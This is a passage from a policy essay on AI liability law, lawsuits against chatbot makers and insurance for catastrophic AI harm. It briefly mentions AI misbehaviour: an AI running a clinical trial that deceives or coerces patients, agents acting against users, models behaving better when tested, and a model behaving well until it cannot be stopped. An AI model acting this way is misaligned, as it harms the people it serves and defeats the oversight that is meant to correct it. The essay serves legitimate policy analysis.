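AI makes each of these elements harder to prove, beginning with defect and breach. An engineer can examine a car's brakes after a crash, but nobody can find the part of a model's weights that produced a harmful sentence. Claimants therefore challenge the company's decisions about the model, such as how long it tested, what it warned users about, and whether the system ends a conversation about self-harm. The evidence is in internal messages and test results, which claimants can usually get only through discovery, when a court makes each side hand over documents. The case must normally survive a motion to dismiss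 first. *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (2024) lists the effort of proving a defect, and even causation, among the main obstacles to product liability for AI, and adds that some risks emerge only after a system is on the market.

Causation is hardest to prove when a third party misused the model. Courts are reluctant to hold a company liable for someone else's deliberate crime unless the company could have foreseen it. A widow is suing OpenAI in federal court over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI has also raised a free-speech defence, which the widow disputes, according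 to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

After an attack with a biological weapon, a developer would find it harder to argue that the misuse of its model was unforeseeable, because the leading companies test their models for that danger. But the victims would still have to show that the attacker could not have carried out the attack using a textbook, a search engine or another company's model instead. Proving this may be impossible if the attacker is dead or unknown.

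Several firms may also share responsibility. One company trains the model, another adapts it for an app, a third runs the servers, and a customer connects the app to its own systems. Each can blame the others, and the victim may not know which had control. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a solution from nuclear power law. For defined critical events, the frontier developer alone would be liable, up to a fixed cap and regardless of the care it took, so victims would know whom to sue. But an app maker that had removed the safeguards would escape liability, and victims or the state would bear any loss above the cap.

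Victims may not be compensated even for losses they can prove. Both kinds of claim mainly cover injury to people and property, and courts usually refuse compensation for purely financial losses to strangers. If an AI agent shut down a payment network for a week, shops could lose billions of dollars in sales and have no tort claim for most of that loss.

### Garcia, Raine and the other private suits

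The most influential ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google, which had links to the technology, in federal court in Florida. Her claims included negligence, product liability and wrongful death.

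In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. The company had argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write, but Conway declined to treat the output as speech at that stage. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component, which is one way to extend liability to a chatbot company's suppliers.

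The opinion is a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, which other courts can follow or ignore. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the evidence and no appeal court reviewed the ruling. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) cites a Politico writer who called the opinion AI's "Big Tobacco Moment", which seems too strong for a ruling of this kind. The line between an app's design and its ideas will also be hard to apply, because a chatbot's tone is arguably both.

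*Raine v. OpenAI* will test the question in California. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025, and in August his parents filed the first wrongful-death suit over ChatGPT. They claim strict product liability and negligence, alleging that OpenAI rushed its safety testing and that its systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. If that figure is right, it rebuts the usual defence that a company could not have known about a particular user. OpenAI responds that Adam was already at risk, that he broke the terms of use by getting around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

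In February 2026 the state court in San Francisco coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including Raine's, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. One judge now handles the issues they share. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the motion behind the order discussed eight of the cases, five involving deaths and two involving minors. In four, the claimants argued that OpenAI had broken a statute and that the breach itself proved negligence.

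The group of cases against OpenAI had grown to 33 by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question, still disputed at that date, was whether product liability law applies to ChatGPT. OpenAI argues that it does not, because ChatGPT is a service. The families reply that decisions such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety are product defects.

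A related federal case against OpenAI concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the case in favour of the state proceedings, because they would not resolve every claim. The ruling does not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

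### The states' suits against OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued. They coordinated, shared lawyers and used long identical passages, but each filed a separate suit in their own state's courts, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Including Florida's, nine state courts are considering many of the same claims. All eight attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans, and the group is much smaller than the 42 who sued Meta in 2023, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

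The states rely mainly on consumer protection law. They chiefly claim that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it knew of serious dangers. They allege that the chatbot has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. This approach avoids some of the difficulties the families face, because under most such laws a state can win penalties by proving that a company misled the public, without showing that a particular conversation caused a particular death.

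The suits also cover AI agents that act against their users' wishes. The states cite OpenAI's admissions about the July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Iowa's suit includes a separate count on how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Idaho alleges that OpenAI's conduct has created "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). That allegation is unusual for a consumer suit, and Idaho would have trouble proving it.

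OpenAI points to its protections for children, including parental controls and the teen version of ChatGPT it introduced in August. It also told reporters that a review of misaligned models had found nothing close to the July incident. Fortune notes that the allegations may all concern events before August, but the states doubt that the current version is any safer.

The eight U.S. states suing OpenAI want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. Some also want limits on developing self-improving models unless the models can be shown to align with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Such an order would be close to a licensing requirement, even though it would come from a suit about past conduct. A state judge would have to decide what counts as showing alignment, without the staff or testers of a licensing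 authority.

A settlement seems more likely. In August Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to end claims by nearly every state. OpenAI might accept similar terms for teenagers' accounts long before any court rules on self-improving models.

### What these cases can show about catastrophic harm

The private suits could settle several legal questions that would matter after a much larger disaster. If the San Francisco court treats ChatGPT as a product, victims of an AI-assisted attack could argue that the model used in the attack was also a product. The Florida State University case could clarify when a developer is liable for a user's crime. Discovery may also reveal how companies weigh safety tests against launch dates, and those decisions affect every kind of risk.

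The lawsuits are much less informative about how well liability would deter a catastrophe. In the suicide cases, the victim is known, a transcript records every exchange, and the company can pay. If AI helped someone cause a pandemic, there might be no transcript, and the damages would bankrupt any developer. A company could also fix everything the families complain of without making its models any less useful to someone building a weapon. The claims about AI agents are more relevant because they concern loss of control, but the incidents behind them did limited damage.

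### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has the most developed plan for using liability to reduce catastrophic risk. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he accepts that current law is inadequate for this, because most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes two main changes to the law.

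One proposal is to make developers strictly liable by treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. Under the leading American statement of the rule, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to dynamite and to a neighbour's pet tiger, whose owner must pay for a bite however careful he was.

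Strict liability matters because nobody yet knows how to make a powerful model reliably safe. A developer that used every known safety method and still released a dangerous model might not be negligent, since a court would struggle to name a precaution the developer had missed. Under strict liability, the developer would still have to pay for the harm, so it would have to consider whether to release the model at all.

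Courts could resist the comparison. Chatbots are common, with hundreds of millions of users, although only a few companies train frontier models. The risk of catastrophe is also much more contested than the danger of dynamite. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) points out that strict liability normally rests on the idea that someone created a danger they could control. That idea fits a model on the developer's own servers better than one whose weights are public.

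Strict liability alone would do nothing about harms too large for anyone to pay for. Weil would therefore also have courts award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, in smaller cases where the same conduct had risked a catastrophe. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces them. Some fall ill and sue. The developer was lucky that the system's misalignment came to light in a way people survived, and the developer would pay for the risk as well as the injuries. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, but Weil would drop that requirement.

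He suggests several supporting changes. Courts would take a broad view of which AI harms are foreseeable, and damages for a death would better reflect the value of the life lost. Legislatures could require liability insurance, put part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund, and announce the rules before the first case so developers could plan for them.

### The formula with numbers

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil sets out how to calculate each claimant's share:

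S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm, at the time of training or release, from disasters too large to compensate. CP is the claimant's own compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the system. EP measures how much precautions against the claimant's kind of injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure over all the compensable harm.

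Suppose tests suggest a 1% chance that a model is able to cause a $10 trillion disaster, and a 0.1% chance that it would do so if able. (These numbers and the ones that follow are hypothetical.) Multiplying them gives

N = 0.01 × 0.001 × $10 trillion = $100 million

Suppose also that the model causes $50 million of compensable harm. Of this, $10 million comes from deceiving people, which is closely tied to the catastrophic risk, with an EP of 0.8. The other $40 million comes from ordinary mistakes, such as bad tax advice, with an EP of 0.05. The average, weighted by the size of the harm, is

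EA = (10 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.05) / 50 = 0.2

A patient with a $1 million injury from deception would then receive $8 million in punitive damages ($100 million × (1/50) × (0.8/0.2)). Someone who lost $1 million through bad tax advice would receive $500,000 in punitive damages.

| Kind of harm | Compensation | Punitive damages per $1 million of harm | Total punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | $10 million | $8 million | $80 million |
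| Ordinary mistakes | $40 million | $0.5 million | $20 million |
| All claims | $50 million | $2 million on average | $100 million |

The punitive damages total N, so the developer pays $150 million in all, which equals the compensable harm plus the risk the developer imposed on everyone else. A $30 million precaution that halved the catastrophic risk but left the ordinary injuries unchanged would save the developer nothing under normal damages. Under Weil's formula it would save $50 million, so the developer would buy it.

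The formula defines CT as the harm expected in advance, but Weil suggests that a court could estimate it from the harm the system actually did. These amounts can differ greatly. Suppose there was a one-in-ten chance of any compensable accident, and the court divided $100 million among the victims when one happened. Before the accident, the developer's expected payment would have been only $10 million. To raise that expected payment to $100 million, the court would have to award $1 billion after the accident. It would therefore need to estimate how likely the smaller accident was, as well as the catastrophe.

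### Can courts price a catastrophe?

Juries would have to estimate the probability of events that have never happened. Weil uses a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction as an illustration. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million and future generations are ignored, that risk is worth $80 billion. If credible experts disagreed over whether the chance was one in 100 million or one in 10,000, the damages would range from $800 million to $8 trillion.

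Weil argues that the jury should ask what risk a reasonable person would have estimated with the information the developer had or should have had. Experts would use model evaluations to estimate the risk from specific pathways to disaster, and the total would be a lower bound on the overall risk. The jury would not raise its estimate in light of the accident, since nobody knew of it at release. A range of estimates might be acceptable, and the jury could choose a figure within it.

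This helps less than it may seem, because the acceptable range could itself be enormous. Current evaluations are much better at showing what a model can do than at measuring a one-in-a-thousand tendency to do it. Jurors who have just heard from injured patients may also struggle to ignore the accident. But a licensing authority faces the same uncertainty when it decides whether a model is safe enough, even if it never writes down a probability. And even if individual juries were wrong, a developer that could pay would still expect to pay about the right amount, as long as the juries' errors roughly balanced out.

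The Constitution also limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation will satisfy due process. The patient's award of eight times compensation might survive. In the extinction example, with the same $50 million of compensable harm, punitive damages would average $1,600 for every dollar of compensation.

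The Court has sometimes allowed larger multiples when the conduct could have done the claimant much more harm than it did. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company directly for harm to people outside the case, and most of N is a risk to such people. Weil could reply that he would use the damages to deter and price risk, not to punish, but courts would have to accept that new purpose for punitive damages. A statute would make the rules clearer but would not remove the constitutional limits. Many states also cap punitive damages, and their legislatures would have to lift those caps.

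An $80 billion award could bankrupt many developers, which would bring back the judgment-proof problem that the formula was meant to solve. Weil would address this partly by requiring more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of his talk. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, raises a related objection to strict liability in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026). He argues that strict liability for enterprises could hurt the people it is meant to protect, because it makes insuring against their injuries more expensive.

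The proposal depends above all on a smaller accident happening before a catastrophe. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that developers might prevent such accidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He replies that the formula should give heavy weight to how closely an injury is tied to that risk. With the numbers above, however, this weight only determines how the victims divide the $100 million. A developer that prevented every deception case but left the catastrophic risk unchanged would still owe the whole sum to the victims of ordinary mistakes. If it prevented every compensable harm, it would pay nothing.

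If a model behaved well until it could no longer be stopped, there would also be no earlier harm to sue over. Weil accepts that liability leaves gaps for other policies to fill, but still argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that it should be at the centre of AI governance. He was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Their view seems stronger for sudden catastrophes. Weil's seems stronger for failures that also happen on a smaller scale, where his plan would give developers a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of yet.

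### American bills to widen or limit liability

Congress could settle by statute whether AI systems are products. The AI LEAD Act, which Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would define them as products and create a federal right to sue. Developers would be liable for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, and selling it in an unreasonably dangerous condition. A company that deployed someone else's system could also be liable if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. Injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue, and states could keep stronger protections. Congress has not passed the bill.

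The bill would help most with ordinary injuries. It would spare claimants the argument over whether software is a service, but they would still have to prove causation. It does not include damages like those Weil proposes for disasters that were risked but did not happen.

Other legislators want to limit liability for companies that meet safety conditions. In February 2026 Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. It would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

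A developer would qualify only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It would also have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a transparency report when it released the model. A developer with a similar protocol could instead agree to be bound by the EU's safety requirements, or let a federal agency test its models. A developer would not need new documents for a model that posed no materially new risk compared with one it had already evaluated.

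The shield would have protected merely negligent developers from liability for the worst harms. A company that had published its documents could still have been sued if its carelessness helped a terrorist kill 99 people, but not if it helped kill 100. Developers would also have written their own protocols, and the bill set no minimum safety standard for the model, so a company could have earned immunity by meeting a very low standard of its own.

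The best argument for the bill is that liability does little to deter the largest catastrophes, so the state would lose little by trading it for disclosure. But the shield would also have covered an accident causing $2 billion in damage, which the largest developers could easily afford to pay for.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it, with an Anthropic official calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The full Senate never voted on it. After several deadline extensions, the bill returned on 22 May to the committee where it had started, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page.

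Illinois legislators passed a different frontier bill, SB 315, which has no such shield. WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, as with the frontier laws of California and New York, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A victim therefore cannot sue a developer simply for breaking one of these statutes, but can still bring an ordinary tort claim.

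### The EU's two liability directives

The European Union considered making fault easier to prove and then dropped the plan. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the system's harmful output. The company could then have tried to disprove the link. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October.

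The revised Product Liability Directive remains, and it also helps claimants with evidence. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It defines software, including AI, as a product, which settles a question that divides American courts. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, so the directive would not cover a hobbyist's model, but a company that builds such a model into a commercial product can still be liable.

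Under the directive, claimants do not have to prove fault, only a defect, damage and a causal link. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. This is the directive's most important provision for AI, because it shifts part of the burden of proof for an opaque system to the company that built it.

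Under the directive, the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and the victim can recover the full loss from either. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue its importer or authorised representative. A company cannot reduce what it owes a victim merely because a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the harm. The claimant must still show that the product was defective, and a court might not consider a model defective just because a determined criminal got past its safeguards.

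The directive removes member states' option under the old law to cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. However, only individuals can claim, and purely financial loss is not covered. If an AI agent wrecked a hospital's systems, the hospital would have to rely on contracts or national tort law, where it might still need to prove fault, which the withdrawn directive would have made easier.

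## Insurance for large AI harms

A court award is worth little to victims if the developer cannot pay it. Most governments require drivers to carry liability insurance for this reason, and several writers want a similar rule for frontier developers. They hope insurance would also prevent harm, because insurers lose money on accidents and can press developers to reduce risks before one happens.

### How an insurer could act before harm

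Before selling a policy, the insurer would examine the developer's test results, security and staff, and estimate how likely its models were to cause a covered harm. It would charge more for riskier models and attach conditions, such as having outside testers regularly attack the safeguards. It could inspect the developer during the year and decline to renew the policy if the developer refused to fix a serious problem.

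Where the law forbids a developer to operate without insurance, losing cover has much the same effect as losing a licence. But the decision is made by an insurer with its own money at stake, and the developer can try another insurer. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue make the general case for insurers as private regulators in an article for the Cato Institute. They argue that government regulators have no information advantage on average and are not paid for performance.

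A liability insurer pays only what its policyholder owes, so the developer must also be liable for the harm. *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025), from the Institute for Law & AI, criticises the draft *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* for suggesting that insurance without liability would make companies bear the costs they cause. If Illinois had passed SB 3444, which would have shielded many developers from claims over the worst harms, insurers would have had little reason to worry about those harms.

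### One policy, with numbers

Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few might sell a frontier developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. Typical cyber insurance costs 0.05% to 0.5%. For example, a developer with $10 billion in assets might buy a policy with a $500 million limit at 8%, paying $40 million a year. It would also agree to bear the first $50 million of any loss, which would give it a reason to stay careful.

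| Harm | Developer pays | Insurer pays | Victims or taxpayers bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $50 million | $250 million | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $4.5 billion | $500 million | Nothing |
| $30 billion | $10 billion, and is bankrupt | $500 million | $19.5 billion |

An insurer can reward safety through the premium even in years when nothing goes wrong. If it cut the rate from 8% to 6% in return for better protection of the model's weights, the developer would save $10 million a year.

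But the insurer has no financial interest in losses above its $500 million limit. The precaution in the earlier worked example cost $200 million and cut the chance of a $100 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. It would save this insurer an expected $2.5 million and the developer an expected $50 million, so even together they would not pay for it. With a $20 billion limit, about the commercial maximum, their combined expected saving would be only $150 million. The limit would have to reach $30 billion for the saving to cover the precaution's cost.

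Inspection may be worth more than the premium here. An inspector sent to protect the insurer's $500 million might find that an outsider could steal the weights, and fixing that weakness would also reduce the $100 billion risk. Inspection helps only with problems that are cheap enough for the insurer to look for and the developer to fix.

### Required cover, pools and a government backstop

Trout would require insurance only from the few developers at the frontier, and only for specified catastrophes, with coverage limits of about $2 billion or more. Insurers would need a high financial strength rating and could not exclude chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, critical infrastructure failures, or systemic failures among AI agents. A developer could not satisfy the rule with a pure captive, an insurance company that insures only its owner. Trout expects much less from a broad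 mandate with limits of around $100 million, because insurers would exclude the catastrophes and the largest companies would use their captives.

Insurers might refuse to sell the cover that Trout wants developers to buy, and he expects them not to offer much above $500 million. He would prefer a mutual, which is a non-profit insurer owned by its policyholders. AI companies would insure one another, pay premiums according to their risk, and perhaps lend the mutual their engineers. If they did not form one, the government could make insurers offer cover through a joint underwriting association, which would probably charge more. The American nuclear power industry has both a mutual and a joint underwriting association.

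A mutual of AI companies would spread risk poorly. If six developers each paid 8% of a $2 billion limit, they would contribute $960 million a year, so a single full claim would use up about two years of premiums. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, accepts that pooling works badly for rare disasters, but thinks the value lies in the modelling and monitoring an insurer would do with so much money at risk. A pool with no competitors would also have great power, because a developer it turned away could not buy insurance elsewhere.

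*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests covering larger losses in layers. Ordinary insurers would pay first, then an industry mutual and investors in catastrophe bonds, who lose their money if a specified disaster happens, and the government would cover the rest. The proposal follows the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear accidents, under which insurers cover about $500 million and the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more. Any further loss falls to the government, although the Act only commits Congress to decide how to compensate the victims. With layers of the same size, private money would pay $13.5 billion of the $30 billion harm above and the public would pay $16.5 billion. The cost of a $5 trillion pandemic would fall almost entirely on the public.

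Trout and colleagues argue that the government should ask for something in return, such as security requirements, transparency or a share of the premiums. The government could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of models, which no private tester could produce. Trout and colleagues contrast Price-Anderson, which has earned the government modest net revenue, with the federal terrorism insurance programme set up after the 11 September 2001 attacks. They call that programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it made policyholders less careful.

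*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compares these structures and finds that a government backstop has the most capacity but the weakest political prospects, because no mass AI loss has yet created pressure for one. It considers captives and mutual pools more plausible in the near term, at least for companies with similar risks. Congress may not create a backstop until a mass loss occurs, which would be too late on the single-try view.

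### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Most insurance for AI losses has been silent cover, under policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. In March 2026, Trout and colleagues estimated that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was of this kind. Insurers had not priced the risk and often did not know how much of it they held.

Insurers have started to remove coverage for AI harms from general liability policies. The Insurance Services Office, a part of the data company Verisk that drafts wording for American insurers, wrote new standard exclusions that took effect in January 2026. The forms define generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses, including text, images and code, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That definition includes both a simple image generator and an agent that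 moves money. Insurers can choose whether to use the forms, and some, including W. R. Berkley and Cincinnati Financial, filed their own. US regulators had approved over 80% of such filings by July, as Trout and colleagues report.

An insurer that files an exclusion may not use it, and in July it was too early to know how widely insurers would use them, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026). *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by late August. Customers could not buy the excluded cover back from the ordinary state-regulated market. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November the exclusions were spreading through professional liability policies too.

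Specialist insurers and start-ups sell some replacement policies, which cover losses from false answers, leaked data, copyright infringement and damaged reputations, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues think the largest business users will need ten to a hundred times that much coverage.

Technical standards could help insurers decide which of these customers to cover and how much to charge them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, publishes a standard for AI agents that requires a system to meet set benchmarks in quarterly tests. The best-known international standard requires reliability testing but sets no pass mark. However, the company's standard leaves out controls for the developers of the underlying models, so an insurer could not use it to judge whether a frontier developer was safe.

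Frontier AI developers have little insurance. OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, according to a Financial Times story reported by Insurance Journal (2025), though one source said the figure was much lower. OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money or forming a captive, an insurer of its own. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, OpenAI's insurance broker, said that insurers lacked enough capacity to cover model providers. Anthropic reportedly used some of its own funds towards a $1.5 billion settlement, according to EconoFact. These shortfalls concerned ordinary lawsuits, and the gap is wider for catastrophes. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

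### Pricing without a loss history

Insurers usually set premiums from past claims, and frontier AI has produced few. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect insurers to have the same difficulties with AI that they had with cyber risk. Cyber insurers relied on long questionnaires that missed important technical details, so they based most premiums on a company's revenue and industry, and a company that improved its security often paid no less. Attackers also changed their methods, and after an unexpected surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

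Trout and colleagues would use tests in place of past claims. In simplified form, their premium is

Premium = (cost of a failure × chance of failure per task × number of tasks) / (1 − profit margin)

Insurers adjust the premium for the system's design, the industry and the risk of many claims at once. Suppose an agent makes a $200,000 mistake once in 100,000 tasks and performs a million tasks a year. The expected loss is $2 million a year, and if the insurer's margin is 20% of the premium, the premium is $2.5 million. Testers can run enough tasks to find a failure that common, but they cannot measure the chance of an AI-caused pandemic this way. A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it.

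For rare disasters, insurers would have to rely on expert judgment, which has sometimes worked. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 years of a reactor's operation, while the latest government report at the time estimated one per 20,000 years. According to Trout, the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude. But insurers were badly unprepared for the terrorism losses of 2001 and the business closures during COVID-19. Trout concludes that insurers price a danger reasonably well once they have recognised it, which is a reason to make them work through disaster scenarios in advance.

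Trout also argues that crude prices are better than none. A premium based only on the scale of deployment makes rapid expansion more expensive but does not reward a careful developer. It would therefore do more to address the race for market share than weak safeguards.

### Many claims from one model

Insurance works best when losses are independent, but three companies supply the models behind over 80% of business deployments. An insurer with 1,000 policies, each with a $1 million limit and a 1% chance of a full claim in any year, expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will almost never pay more than $25 million in a year. If every customer uses the same model and one defect causes all the claims, it will usually pay nothing, but about once a century it will owe $1 billion. The expected annual payout is the same in both cases, but the insurer needs about 40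 times as much money available in the second.

For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures in the underlying model and to find separate cover for them. The exclusion protects insurers but leaves their customers exposed to failures they cannot control. It could also be hard to apply, because without good logs nobody may be able to tell whether the model or the customer's own software caused a loss.

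### Moral hazard and the choice between lawyers and engineers

Insurers can limit moral hazard by making the customer bear part of each loss, inspecting the customer, and refusing claims after reckless conduct. But they can also save money by reducing the customer's legal liability without reducing the danger. Schwarcz and Wolff describe cyber insurers bringing in lawyers early, partly to keep an investigation's findings out of later lawsuits. This can prevent both the insurer and the customer from learning which safeguards failed.

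Courts deciding negligence claims often judge care against normal industry practice, so a single insurer covering every developer, as in the pool Trout favours, could save money by keeping that practice undemanding. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which the insurer pays regardless of whether the developer met the industry standard. Like Schwarcz and Wolff, he supports laws that make companies disclose risks and incidents, since insurers have not managed to gather enough of this information themselves.

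### Evidence from other kinds of insurance

Insurers have a long record of safety work. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment, and building codes later adopted many of its standards. American workplace injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, after states had made employers responsible for injuries and required them to carry insurance. Trout gives insurers' inspectors and engineers much of the credit, but their contribution is hard to measure because machinery and working practices were also improving.

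Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), one of several studies of environmental insurance that Trout cites, isolates the effect better. It found that leaks from underground fuel tanks fell by more than 20% after a state closed its public clean-up fund and tank owners had to buy private insurance priced by risk. But insurers already knew which tanks were likely to leak and had thousands to compare, and they have neither advantage with frontier models.

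Nuclear power is a closer match, with few companies to insure, very large possible losses and a specialist insurer whose engineers inspect plants. Premiums can vary by up to about 40% depending on engineering safety reports, and serious incidents at American plants have fallen by more than a factor of ten. But reactors change slowly, while an AI developer may replace its best model within months. A federal regulator also licenses and inspects every American reactor, so the nuclear record is better evidence for adding insurance to licensing than for replacing licensing with insurance.

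## California's SB 1047, the vetoed bill of 2024

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that combined most of the instruments described so far. It would have required safety measures before training, prohibited releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and added audits, incident reports and penalties afterwards. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it that February. The State Assembly passed it by 49 votes to 15 in late August (Senator Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*). The Senate then accepted the Assembly's amendments by 30 to 9 (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

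### Which models and harms the bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, adjusting it by training it on more data, became the developer of a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

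From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year. It could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation. Because computing tends to get cheaper, the $100 million minimum would have excluded larger and larger models. If the cost of 10^26 operations fell from $100 million to $50 million over a few years, a developer could then have used almost 2 × 10^26 operations without being covered.

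The original developer also had duties concerning modified copies of its model, called covered model derivatives. The August amendments seem to have left a gap here. Read literally, the final definition includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, but removing a model's safeguards can cost far less. The gap may not have mattered much, since the developer still had to test how dangerous its model could become after such changes.

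The bill addressed only what it called critical harm. This included mass casualties, a term the bill did not define, from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it. Harm on the same scale counted if a model caused it while acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. The bill also covered other grave harms of comparable severity.

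The bill excluded harm that came from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's model had not materially enabled. After an attack, a court would therefore have had to consider whether the attacker could have carried it out without the model. Victims face the same problem of causation in tort law.

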